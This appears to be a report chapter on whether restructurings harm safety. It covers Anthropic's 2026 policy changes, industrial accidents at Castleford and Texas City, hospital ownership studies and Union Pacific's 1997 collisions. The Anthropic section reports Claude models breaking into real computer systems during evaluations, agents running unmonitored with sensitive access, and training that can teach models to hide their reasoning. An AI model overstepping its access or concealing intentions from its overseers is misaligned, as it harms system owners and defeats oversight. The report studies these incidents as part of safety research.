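Anthropic made its most disputed change to safety policy before it filed for a share listing. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, issued in February 2026, replaced firm rules with a more flexible system of published goals and regular risk reports. In criticisms that appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objects that Version 3 abandoned the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was under control. He also criticises the company's frontier compliance framework as weaker and says it contains no binding rules on the use of models inside the company.

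Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. He argued that the company had made other sacrifices for safety, such as strong protections against biological misuse, and that it can do more to raise industry standards if its models are among the best. Rules written for earlier models can require the wrong safeguards, but a promise to stop matters most when the developer has strong reasons to continue. If the developer can rewrite the promise at that point, outsiders have little reason to rely on it.

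The 2026 revision changed a relatively strong framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34% against a median of 18%, and was the only company to describe a senior risk officer's job in detail. The scores cover written promises, not whether companies kept them. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders struggle to tell sensible adaptation from retreat without a log of changes.

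Anthropic has since provided something close to such a log. Its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. They include new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and changes to how the company redacts and reviews its reports. The test that Barkett and colleagues propose requires asking what prompted each change. The February revision came more than three months before the confidential filing. Companies prepare for listings long before they file, so the gap does not rule out a connection, but no public evidence establishes one.

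### Departures and testing incidents at Anthropic

The best-known departure from Anthropic was that of Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research. He resigned in February, the same month as the new policy and nine months before the listing. In a public letter, he wrote that it was hard, inside the company and outside it, to let values govern actions. Anthropic has also gained safety researchers Jan Leike, John Schulman and Andrea Vallone from OpenAI, though Schulman stayed only about six months. Industry retention figures also favour Anthropic, but they cover staff in general and don't measure retention on its safety teams.

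On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed its most serious known failures of the year, three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

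Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some that also involved internet access. Staff discovered the omission and a fourth incident in August, while gathering material for an outside review by METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). They then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The fourth incident dated from January, months before the listing process formally began, and the same partner had built all four evaluations, so a weak check on a supplier explains the incidents better than the listing does.

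The August risk report also disclosed lapses or weaknesses in controls. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz, lists a case of unrestricted agents working without monitoring while they had access to sensitive resources. It also describes training that put grading pressure on models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its intentions from people who read that reasoning. Anthropic published these disclosures less than three months before its shares began trading, although it had an obvious commercial reason to keep quiet.

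### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has repeatedly examined Anthropic's risk reports, giving outsiders some evidence independent of the company's own judgement. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the part of the August report about models acting against their developers' wishes. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and they found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. After seeing material withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

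This review assessed the safeguards in July, four months before the shares began trading, so it cannot show the effect of the listing. It was also fairly light, since the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions.

METR's reviews of a different risk, AI automating research, allow a rough comparison over time. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but now thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.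 More capable models are enough to explain the greater concern, and METR had criticised the company's evidence before the first listing document was filed.

Outside access grew during the same period. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that the METR staff also received company hardware and workspace, and that Anthropic could not veto their risk analysis. These terms gave METR more independence than those of the earlier review.

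Evaluators can still get access to evidence more easily than permission to publish it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could at least disclose that the redactions mattered, so readers know they cannot fully check the conclusions.

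Anthropic had been listed for just over two weeks by early December, which was too short for its new shareholders to have much effect on its safety work. Its next risk report, due by February 2027, will be the first to cover a period in which delaying a model could affect the share price.

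## Chemical plants and refineries: reorganisations before major accidents

Most of the AI restructurings described so far happened within the past three years, so their slower effects may not have appeared yet. Chemical plants and refineries have a longer record, and official investigators have examined the worst accidents there in detail. The investigators can often say which task went wrong and who was responsible for it.

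### The fire at Castleford

On 21 September 1992, workers at the Hickson & Welch chemical factory in Castleford, in northern England, were clearing sludge out of a tank used for distilling organic liquids. They had heated the sludge with steam for about three hours to soften it. The sludge contained compounds that become unstable when hot, and a runaway reaction sent a jet of flame out of the tank's open hatch. The flame cut through a control building and struck a four-storey office block. Four employees in the control building and a young office worker died.

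HSE's *The fire at Hickson & Welch Ltd* (1994) reports that the company had begun reorganising its management in August 1991. It abolished the post of plant manager. Each plant manager had run a small production team. Senior operatives became team leaders and answered to an area manager. The area manager for this part of the factory was responsible for more than 70 people and had also taken over maintenance from the engineering department. Several area managers had complained to senior management about their workload. The team leaders in this area took up their new role only on 7 September 1992, two weeks before the fire.

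The team leader who issued the work permits that day had not worked on the plant for ten years. The company had provided a refresher course on the permit system but none on the plant. None of the three permits mentioned raking out sludge. The area manager was dealing with several other problems while one of his assistants was on holiday. He mistakenly believed the sludge was stable tar when he ordered the steam. Nobody had analysed a sample, and the thermometer was above the sludge, so it could not measure the sludge's temperature.

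The area manager had worked at the factory for over 30 years and had once managed this plant. The reorganisation had kept his knowledge in the company but left him little time to use it, a loss that would not show up in a count of departures.

In May 1991 the company had set new standards for investigating accidents and analysing tasks, but HSE found that the restructuring interrupted progress towards them. Area managers were also missing their targets for planned inspections, reportedly for lack of time.

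But much of the danger predated the reorganisation. Nobody had opened the tank for cleaning in 30 years. In 1988 the company changed its process, which left more of the unstable by-products in the tank. The area manager at the time had written that distilling large amounts of potentially unstable material there was "not wise", but later trials seemed to show a wider margin of safety. The factory had formal cleaning procedures for other stills, but nobody applied them to this one. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, lists poor management of organisational change as one of several root causes, along with poor control of the work, inadequate training and occupied buildings too close to the plant.

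The reorganisation therefore weakened the supervision that might have caught the hazard, though it did not create the hazard itself. This happened shortly before an unusual job made that supervision essential. HSE concluded that a thorough assessment of the cleaning job could have prevented the fire. It prosecuted the company rather than individual managers because it blamed the deaths mainly on an accumulation of management failures. Hickson & Welch pleaded guilty, and the court fined it £250,000.

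### Britain's three-step method

CHIS7, HSE's 2003 information sheet on organisational change, opens with the example of Castleford. HSE had found that companies often checked organisational changes less carefully than equipment changes. A chemical company normally has to document the hazards and get approval before altering a pipe. HSE asked for a similar process, in three steps, when a company wants to remove a layer of managers.

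The company first adopts a written procedure that covers small changes as well as large ones, and makes a senior, influential manager responsible for the safety side. It keeps a register of the people who help control the major hazards and what each does, so planners do not have to start from nothing each time. Staff and contractors take part in the decisions because they know how the work is really done. Independent experts then challenge the plan.

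The risk assessment comes next and relies on two techniques. In task mapping, planners identify everyone the change affects and list each person's tasks, including paperwork, emergency duties and other work outside the main job. They record the skills and hours each task requires. They compare the old organisation with the new one and look for tasks assigned to nobody, people who need training, excessive workloads and jobs that one person would have to do at the same time. A map of Hickson & Welch would have had to show who inherited each of the plant manager's duties, such as deciding whether an unfamiliar cleaning job was safe. Adding up the hours would also have tested whether the area manager could do everything on his list.

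Task mapping can show that every job has an owner, but the new team may still be unable to cope in an emergency. Planners therefore also run scenario tests, which check on paper or in an exercise whether the proposed team could handle foreseeable breakdowns and emergencies. For an AI developer, a suitable scenario might be a model breaking out of its test environment in the same week as a release review.

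The assessment should also produce indicators for tracking the change, and HSE wants companies to start measuring them before the reorganisation begins. If 40 repairs are overdue afterwards, managers need to know whether the figure was 10 or 60 beforehand to tell whether the backlog has grown. HSE prefers measures that can give warning before an accident, such as overtime and maintenance backlogs.

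The last step is to implement the change and monitor it. The company should phase the work, provide cover for people in training and have experienced staff support anyone in a new role. It must not cut staff or reorganise until it has completed the actions the assessment requires, because if it discovers a missing skill after dismissing the specialist, it may not get that person back. HSE wants criteria for deciding when the new organisation is ready, and tells managers to be prepared to reverse a decision if the risk proves significant. It also asks them to plan later reviews, because harm may not appear until six months to a year after the change.

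CHIS7 is guidance, but HSE says that following it satisfies British employers' general legal duties to control risk. Onshore sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances must also revise their safety reports when organisational changes could significantly affect the control of major accidents. Nuclear sites face a stricter licence condition. HSE gives no figures for how many accidents the method prevents, so the case for it rests on past failures and the logic of each check.

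### The explosion at Texas City

The best-documented accident after a merger happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, on 23 March 2005. While restarting a unit after maintenance, operators pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge showed the liquid falling when it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm failed. Liquid overflowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such discharges, and shot out of a stack open to the air. Its vapour ignited, killing 15 contract workers in and around nearby trailers and injuring 180 people.

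In *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) blamed the explosion on failures at every level of BP, including badly managed mergers, reorganisations and budget cuts. The board had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held 370 interviews.

BP merged with Amoco, the previous owner of the Texas City refinery, on 31 December 1998. In 1999 BP's chief executive set a target of cutting costs by at least 25% from their 1998 level by 2001. The head of one BP refinery thought the cut unsafe and refused to carry it out in full, but Texas City cut its fixed costs by 23% in one year. Its managers spent less on maintenance, inspection staff, fire drills and training. Spending on equipment needed for safe operation and legal compliance fell by 45%. The central training staff shrank from 28 people in 1998 to 8 in 2004.

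After the merger, BP also disbanded Amoco's central group for process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases) and left most of the work to individual businesses. From 2001 to 2004, the refinery's process safety staff also served neighbouring chemical plants and no longer reported directly to the head of the refinery.

The refinery's plant manager also changed often. BP set up an independent panel on the CSB's recommendation to examine its safety culture, led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The Baker Panel counted nine plant managers since 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003. Consultants who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion told its leaders that they had "never seen an organization with such a history of leadership changes".

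Some of these decisions can be connected to the crew on duty that morning. BP's staffing assessment had recommended a second control-room operator for every start-up of the unit, but BP did not assign one. No supervisor or technical expert with the right knowledge oversaw the start-up, and the operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Their training had not prepared them well for abnormal conditions, and they had no simulator to practise on.

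BP's policy required managers to check that organisational changes were safe. Managers discussed the changes informally but generally did not do the formal review. The CSB concluded that reviewing the changes properly would have made the disaster less likely.

### Weaknesses that predated the merger

The history of the blowdown drum is the strongest evidence against blaming the merger. The original system dated from the 1950s, and nobody had ever connected it to a flare, which would have burned off the vapour safely. Amoco, and later BP, passed up several chances to connect it.

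| Date | Owner | Spending and staffing | Blowdown drums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | Amoco | Capital spending starts a fall that reaches 84% by 2000 | Planners propose removing the stacks; Amoco drops a $400 million plan |
| 1994 | Amoco | A review predicts large savings from cutting staff | The regulator settles a 1992 citation of a similar drum without requiring a flare |
| 1997 | Amoco | | Amoco replaces the ageing drum with a similar one, still without a flare |
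| 1999 | BP | BP orders cuts of 25% | |
| 2002 | BP | A study warns of a possible major accident | Engineers propose a flare; BP chooses a cheaper option |
| 2003 | BP | Managers seek further savings | BP cancels changes to this unit as a project's budget grows from $6 million to $89 million |
| Late 2004 | BP | BP asks for another 25% cut for 2005 and later restores less than half | |

According to BP, fixed costs at the refinery fell by 52% between 1992 and 1999, a period that includes BP's own 23% cut in 1999. If both figures measure the same costs, every $100 spent in 1992 had fallen to about $62 by 1998, under Amoco, and to $48 a year later, under BP. Amoco therefore made about $38 of the $52 reduction, or almost three-quarters.

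BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety. EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast* reported a spokesperson as saying that the company's own accident investigation had not named funding as a root cause. But BP's internal analysis in 2002 had linked the refinery's poor condition to falling maintenance spending "over the last decade". That undermines BP's defence, and it also places some of the blame on the refinery's previous owner.

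The Baker Panel found significant process safety problems at all five of BP's US refineries, including one that BP had owned before it merged with Amoco. A change of owner cannot explain the problems at that refinery. BP's general approach to safety fits the evidence better, although the merger did extend that approach to refineries that Amoco had run.

The merger left BP with an old and dangerous plant. BP then cut training and maintenance, moved its safety specialists and repeatedly changed its managers, all of which made the plant harder to run safely. The evidence supports blaming those decisions for part of the risk, but it does not show that the refinery would have been safe under Amoco, which had run the same drum without a flare for years.

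### Delayed effects

More than six years passed between the merger and the explosion, but the merger could still have contributed. Neglected pipes take years to corrode, and experienced operators can make up for poor training until they leave. A disaster may also need several failures on the same day. But a longer gap also leaves more time for other causes to arise. By 2005 BP had bought another oil company, ARCO, reorganised the site twice and declared its refining business to be in financial "crisis mode".

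The effect of a reorganisation is even harder to isolate in the case of the aircraft maker Boeing, which merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Many critics argue that the merger put finance ahead of engineering, but the two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people came in 2018 and 2019. In the two decades between, Boeing also came under pressure from a new Airbus model, and its regulator delegated to it more of the work of certifying its own aircraft.

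Investigators can shorten the gap by looking for damage that appears before an accident, and there was plenty at Texas City. The refinery had more than 80 releases of flammable or other hydrocarbons in 2000 and 2001. The 2002 study found many inspections overdue and warned of "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident". In March 2004 a pipe burst and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage, and that September hot water and steam killed two workers. HSE's proposed review after six months to a year would have fallen in 1999 or 2000, early enough to catch some of the decline if managers had measured the right things.

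BP mostly measured safety by injuries. Before the explosion, the refinery's recorded injury rate was a third of the industry average, and in July 2004 its managers reported their best figure ever. Injury rates mainly reflect slips, falls and other common accidents, so they are a poor guide to whether a tower's alarm works. BP's executives therefore received good news about safety while the refinery's process safety manager was warning of serious problems.

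The Baker Panel report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) warned that a long period without an accident may lead to complacency: "People can forget to be afraid." This resembles Vaughan's normalisation of deviance. At an AI developer, overdue tests, shortened reviews and unanswered warnings would signal trouble earlier than a public incident.

Researchers need to compare many similar sites, as they have done with hospitals, to learn what would have happened without the merger. Even a thorough investigation of a single accident cannot show this.

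### Federal and Californian rules

Since 1992, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required hazardous plants to review the effect on safety before changing their chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities. The rule does not explicitly mention organisational changes, so a refinery that must carry out a review before installing a different type of pump can argue that it need not do so before halving its training staff.

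In March 2007 the CSB recommended that OSHA amend the rule to cover organisational changes that may affect process safety: mergers, acquisitions and reorganisations; changes in staffing levels or experience; and policy changes such as budget cuts. A 2002 survey had found that only 44% of chemical processing companies voluntarily included organisational change in their reviews.

OSHA answered that its rule already covered organisational changes when they affected chemicals, equipment or the other listed items, and offered to explain this to its inspectors in a memorandum. In *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013), the CSB rejected that answer. A memorandum is easier to withdraw than a regulation. Companies could also argue in court that the rule's text had never given them fair warning, and a judge might agree that OSHA was making a new rule without following the proper procedure.

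OSHA later considered revising the rule, according to ISHN's *CSB chemical safety facility improvement is in slow mo*. But the recommendation was still open in March 2025, twenty years after the explosion. It was the only one of the CSB's 26 Texas City recommendations not yet closed, the agency reported in *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. By then, industry bodies had written new standards on trailers, worker fatigue and safety indicators, and BP had appointed directors to oversee process safety.

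An amended rule would still depend on enforcement. From 1995 until the explosion, federal OSHA made no planned visits to refineries under its main programme of comprehensive process safety inspections. BP's own policy on organisational change had similarly failed because managers could ignore it without much consequence.

California has gone further than the federal government. Contra Costa County, home to several refineries, published guidance on organisational change in 1999. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, in the same county, the state wrote a new safety rule for refineries, which took effect in October 2017. A refinery must now make a written assessment before it cuts staffing, replaces employees with lower-graded ones, changes shift lengths or gives employees more responsibilities. The requirement covers changes lasting more than 90 days in operations, engineering,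 maintenance, health and safety, or emergency response. Employees take part in the assessment, which must consider human factors such as fatigue and workload.

The Californian rule requires an assessment for changes to people's work at a refinery, such as a new owner's plan to shrink the maintenance crew, but not for a change of ownership alone. It would cover many of the harmful effects of a merger, but it might not cover a head office's decision to disband a central safety group, such as the one BP disbanded after it took over Amoco.

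## Hospitals: measured harm after changes of ownership

Investigators wrote hundreds of pages about Castleford and Texas City because people died there, but nobody wrote such reports on the chemical companies that reorganised in the same years without a fire. Anyone who reads only accident reports may therefore overestimate the danger of restructuring. Suppose 100 plants reorganise and 100 do not, and two plants in each group later explode. The risk is the same in both groups, but someone who studied only the two explosions at reorganised plants would find a reorganisation before each of them.

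Health researchers can avoid this problem by starting with changes of ownership and then measuring any harm that follows, so that they include hospitals where nothing went wrong. They can do this because the United States has thousands of hospitals, many of which change owners, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, keeps standard records of its patients' care.

### Difference-in-differences

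Researchers use the difference-in-differences method to estimate how a change of ownership affects care. They take the change at hospitals with a new owner and subtract the change over the same years at similar hospitals that kept their owner. The subtraction accounts for the possibility that care may have been improving or declining everywhere. Because the method compares changes rather than levels of quality, it also allows for the possibility that buyers may have picked hospitals that were already worse.

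*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) examines 51 US hospitals after private equity firms bought them. These firms buy a company largely with borrowed money, leave it to repay the debt, and often sell it within three to seven years. The table shows how often patients developed infections after certain operations.

| Infections per 10,000 stays for these operations | Before | After | Change |
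|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with a private equity owner | 10.8 | 21.6 | +10.8 |
| Comparison hospitals | 17.5 | 12.6 | −4.9 |
| Difference between the two changes | | | +15.7 |

The infection rate doubled at the 51 bought hospitals, rising by 10.8. It would have fallen by 4.9 if it had followed the comparison group, so the estimated effect is an increase of 15.7. After adjusting for differences between patients, Kannan and colleagues put the increase at 16.0. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from −2.3 to 34.2. That range includes zero, so the increase could have been due to chance. The estimate was imprecise because relatively few patients had these operations.

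The method assumes that both groups would have changed in parallel if there had been no sales. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups were changing in parallel before the sales. If the groups were already diverging, the estimated effect of the sales may include changes that began under the previous owners.

### US hospital mergers

*Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, New England Journal of Medicine, 2020) compared 246 hospitals acquired by other hospitals or hospital systems between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 hospitals that did not change hands. The comparison group excluded hospitals within five miles of an acquired one, since the merger might affect them too.

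Patients' ratings of their care fell at the acquired hospitals. By the third year after the deal, the relative decline was 0.17 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.26), equivalent to a hospital dropping from the 50th percentile to the 41st. The rate of death within 30 days of admission barely changed, with an estimated fall of 0.03 percentage points and an interval from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.14. About 6.5% of patients at comparison hospitals died within 30 days, so the study makes an average relative increase of more than about 2% in the death rate unlikely. Readmissions did not change significantly.

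Acquired hospitals also got better at following recommended procedures for heart problems, pneumonia and surgery. But almost all of this improvement came before the deals, so Beaulieu and colleagues did not attribute it to the new owners. If they had not checked earlier trends, the mergers would have looked beneficial on this measure.

Patient ratings at the acquired hospitals fell steadily for four years. One possible reason is that staff were busy combining the two organisations, but that disruption should fade. The decline was mostly at hospitals whose buyers had poor ratings themselves, which suggests that bad management or staffing practices may have spread from the buyers. Hospitals with high-rated buyers did not show a matching improvement. These comparisons between buyers were exploratory, and the study could not establish the cause.

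Beaulieu's and Kannan's teams both excluded the year of the deal from their estimates. This makes the before-and-after comparison cleaner, but it also removes much of the transition period. The results are therefore better evidence about the effects of the new structure than about the risks of the transition.

### Private equity purchases of hospitals

Kannan and colleagues mainly measured hospital-acquired conditions, a set of injuries and infections that patients did not have when they arrived. They compared the 51 purchased hospitals with 259 similar ones, using about 4.8 million Medicare stays between 2009 and 2019. In the three years after the purchases, these conditions rose by 4.6 per 10,000 stays relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.2). That is an increase of about 25%, or roughly one more case for every 2,200 stays.

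Falls accounted for part of the increase. Bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins, rose by 38% even though the hospitals inserted 16% fewer lines.

After the purchases, deaths in hospital fell by 0.2 percentage points relative to the comparison group, but the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. The hospitals were also admitting slightly younger patients and transferring more of them elsewhere. Counting only deaths in hospital would therefore have made the purchases look more beneficial than they were. New owners can change the mix of patients in other ways. Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, found that 66 bought hospitals lost 12% of their market share in births covered by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

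A newer study by Kannan and other colleagues, published in September 2025, did find more deaths in emergency departments. Miller reported in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* that the researchers compared 49 hospitals bought by private equity with 293 others and found seven extra deaths per 10,000 emergency visits, on a baseline of 52. Fierce Healthcare reported in *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* that deaths in intensive care did not differ significantly.

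Harm may also build up slowly. *Study Shows Patient Care Experience Worsened After Private Equity Acquisition of Hospitals* (2025), from BIDMC, the Boston hospital where some of the researchers work, reported that patients' experience fell further behind with each year under private equity. A single review soon after a purchase would miss much of such a decline.

### Deaths in nursing homes

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,674 US nursing homes that private equity firms bought in 128 deals, using records for 4.2 million short-stay Medicare patients. It compared these homes only with other for-profit homes, so its results concern private equity ownership rather than for-profit ownership in general.

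A plain difference-in-differences calculation showed a small increase of 0.3 percentage points in deaths during the stay or the 90 days after it. But the nursing homes began admitting healthier patients after the purchases, which could hide some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by using how far patients lived from each nursing home. People tend to choose a home nearby, and half of these patients lived within 4.8 miles of theirs. Living closer to a home owned by private equity than to any other makes a person more likely to enter it, but has little to do with how ill that person is. Comparing patients by where they live, rather than by which home they chose, is therefore closer to assigning them to homes at random.

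With this correction, the increase in deaths was about 2 percentage points, or 11% of the average death rate. The standard error was 0.7, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The interval is wide, but even its lower end is above the uncorrected estimate.

The larger figure applies only to patients who choose a home because it is close. Another analysis, with stronger assumptions, put the average effect for all patients at 2.3 points. It also suggested that the patients least inclined to enter a private equity home did no worse there, and perhaps slightly better. Using distance corrects for differences in which patients enter these homes, but not fully for differences in which homes the firms buy. Buyers preferred larger, urban homes with lower ratings, so the result may not hold for a typical home.

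### Acquisitions followed by less harm

In Germany, hospital acquisitions appear to have reduced deaths after heart attacks. *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* (Bayindir, Busse and Schreyögg, 2026) compared 125 acquired hospitals that treated heart attacks with 821 others. At the acquired hospitals, the death rate within 30 days of a heart attack, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 1.24 percentage points relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 2.04). The average death rate was 12.8%. The death rate after strokes did not change significantly.

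Bayindir and colleagues suggest that deaths fell because new owners supplied capital for equipment. German hospitals receive fixed prices and cannot charge more to pay for investment. After acquisition, hospitals became more likely to have a catheterisation laboratory, where doctors reopen blocked heart arteries. However, there were some signs that the trend in having these laboratories already differed at the acquired hospitals before the deals, so this explanation is less certain than the fall in deaths.

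Some US evidence is also favourable. *Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals* (Jiang, Fingar and colleagues, 2021) compared 172 merged rural hospitals with 266 that stayed independent. Deaths from heart attacks, heart failure, strokes and pneumonia fell more at the merged hospitals. Private equity ownership does not always bring measurable harm. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, published in May 2026, reported slightly fewer emergency visits among patients of acquired practices and no significant change in preventable hospital admissions.

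Outside health care, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that workers were injured less often after private equity firms bought listed US companies between 1997 and 2007. They compared the bought workplaces with others of similar size in the same industry over the four years before and after each buyout. The bought workplaces started with about 6.7 injuries per 100 employees a year. Their rate fell by 0.7 to 1.0 relative to the comparison group, or 11% to 15%, and the drop was statistically significant in each version of the calculation.

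Reported injuries did not change in the first year but fell in the second. This delay fits a real change in how the companies worked, since new procedures take time to have an effect. Companies report their own injuries, so worse record-keeping could instead explain the fall. But government inspectors, who arrived unannounced, also found fewer violations, and the probability of a serious one fell by more than a fifth.

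The decline was larger in companies that stock market analysts had scrutinized more closely, and larger after buyouts of listed companies than of private ones. Cohn and colleagues tentatively suggest that leaving the stock market may have relieved pressure for short-term results. If so, listing a company's shares could have the opposite effect, but they did not test that.

The evidence from nuclear power is more disputed. US utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent producers after governments opened electricity markets. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences and found that safety improved. She explained in an article for LSE (2014) that the owner of a working plant has strong incentives to avoid outages. Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai later raised several objections in a replication study, and Hausman answered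 them in *Comment* (2019).

### Buyers, staffing and outcomes

These results conflict on whether a change of owner causes harm, but they are easier to reconcile given what each kind of owner did.

| Organisations | What changed under the new owners | Harm relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| US hospitals, private equity | Full-time staff down 11.6%; emergency department salary spending down 18% | More emergency deaths |
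| US nursing homes, private equity | Front-line nursing hours down about 3%; registered nurses' hours up 10% | More deaths |
| German hospitals, various buyers | Nurse staffing up in the year of the deal and the next; more catheterisation laboratories | Fewer deaths from heart attacks |
| Listed US companies, private equity | Job cuts mainly at workplaces with few injuries; closer monitoring, according to executives | Fewer injuries |

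Harm rose where owners cut the staff who look after patients, and fell where they invested or made their cuts elsewhere. Zirui Song, senior researcher on the emergency department study, told Miller that there "cutting staffing often means cutting the capacity to take care of people".

Staffing is probably only part of the explanation. The same hospitals cut salary spending in intensive care by 16% without a significant rise in deaths there, although they also transferred more patients to other hospitals. Gupta and colleagues used earlier research to calculate that the lost front-line nursing hours would raise the death rate by about 0.25 percentage points, an eighth of the increase they found.

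Total staffing can also hide an important change in the mix of staff. Total nursing hours in the nursing homes fell by only 1.2% because the extra registered nurses offset much of the loss of assistants, who help patients move about and keep them clean. An AI developer's headcount could similarly stay steady while people who write policy replace people who run tests.

Debt may be another common factor. Interest payments at the nursing homes more than tripled after the purchases, and quality fell most in homes with the largest liabilities. Among the listed companies, injuries fell less when the buyout involved more borrowing.

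The findings depend just as much on which outcome is measured. The US mergers made patients less satisfied but had no detectable effect on deaths. Private equity hospitals had more infections and falls, while fewer of their patients died in the hospital. A drop in worker injuries is also weak evidence about the risk of major accidents, since the Texas City refinery had a low injury rate before it exploded.

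### Limits for AI developers

Few of these methods would work well on AI developers. A doubling of surgical infections was statistically uncertain even with 51 affected hospitals, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. Difference-in-differences also needs a stable period before the change. The hospital studies generally used up to three years of data before and after a deal, but OpenAI reportedly reorganised its safety teams three times in 2026.

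AI developers also have no standard count of harm. Medicare defines a fall or an infected central line the same way for every hospital. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, each company had decided for itself what to search for and what to publish. A developer that lost its investigators in a restructuring might report fewer incidents because nobody was looking. A hospital also treats much the same illnesses before and after a sale, whereas a developer's next model may have dangerous abilities that the last one lacked.

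A suitable comparison group would also be hard to find. Beaulieu and colleagues could exclude hospitals close to a merger and still have almost 2,000 left for comparison, but frontier developers all compete for the same customers and researchers. If a safety researcher left OpenAI for Anthropic, comparing the two companies' changes in staff would show a loss of two, although OpenAI lost only one. Any test on AI developers must therefore rely more on the timing and details of individual cases.

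Incentives also differ. A reactor's owner loses revenue when a fault stops the reactor and so has a financial reason to prevent faults, whereas an AI developer usually loses revenue by holding a model back for more tests. Financing varies even among the AI restructurings. Musk's debt-financed purchase of Twitter resembles a private equity buyout, but Anthropic's share listing brought in new capital, so the evidence from indebted hospitals and nursing homes is a poor guide to the listing's effects.

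## Railroads: mergers that need an approved safety plan

For large railroads, the US government tries to prevent harm before a merger begins. Since 2002, a large railroad that wants to take over another has had to file a Safety Integration Plan, which sets out how it will run trains safely during and after the merger. The idea followed a series of fatal accidents at Union Pacific, which had merged without such a plan.

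### The Union Pacific accidents of 1997

Union Pacific took over Southern Pacific, another large western railroad, in 1996, soon after absorbing the Chicago and North Western. In the summer of 1997, Union Pacific trains had five major collisions in ten weeks.

| Date in 1997 | Place | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | Devine, Texas | Two freight trains met head-on | Two crew members and two trespassers |
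| 2 July | Kenefick, Kansas | A train ran past a stop signal and hit another | One engineer |
| 20 August | Fort Worth, Texas | Four unattended locomotives ran away at about 60 mph and hit a departing train | Two crew members |
| 23 August | Shawnee Junction, Wyoming | A coal train hit the rear of a standing train | None |
| 31 August | Barstow, California | A freight train hit the rear of a standing train, and the wreckage struck a third | None |

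Seven people died in these collisions. Accidents in rail yards had killed four more Union Pacific workers since the start of the year. Two further collisions in Texas that October caused only minor injuries.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, began a two-week audit on 23 August with as many as 80 federal and state inspectors. A second team of 87 spent a week on the railroad in November, according to the FRA's *Safety Assurance and Compliance Program Report*. The inspectors found a "fundamental breakdown" in some basic safety procedures.

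The Federal Railroad Administration's full audit, *Safety Assurance and Compliance Program Report of Findings and Recommendations*, contains many examples. Train crews could legally work for 12 hours, but often waited on the train for another two or three until a van or relief crew arrived. One crew spent 22 hours on duty and finished ten miles from home. Crew members told inspectors they could get a day off only by lying about being sick. On one roster of 31 engineers, 18 were on sick leave.

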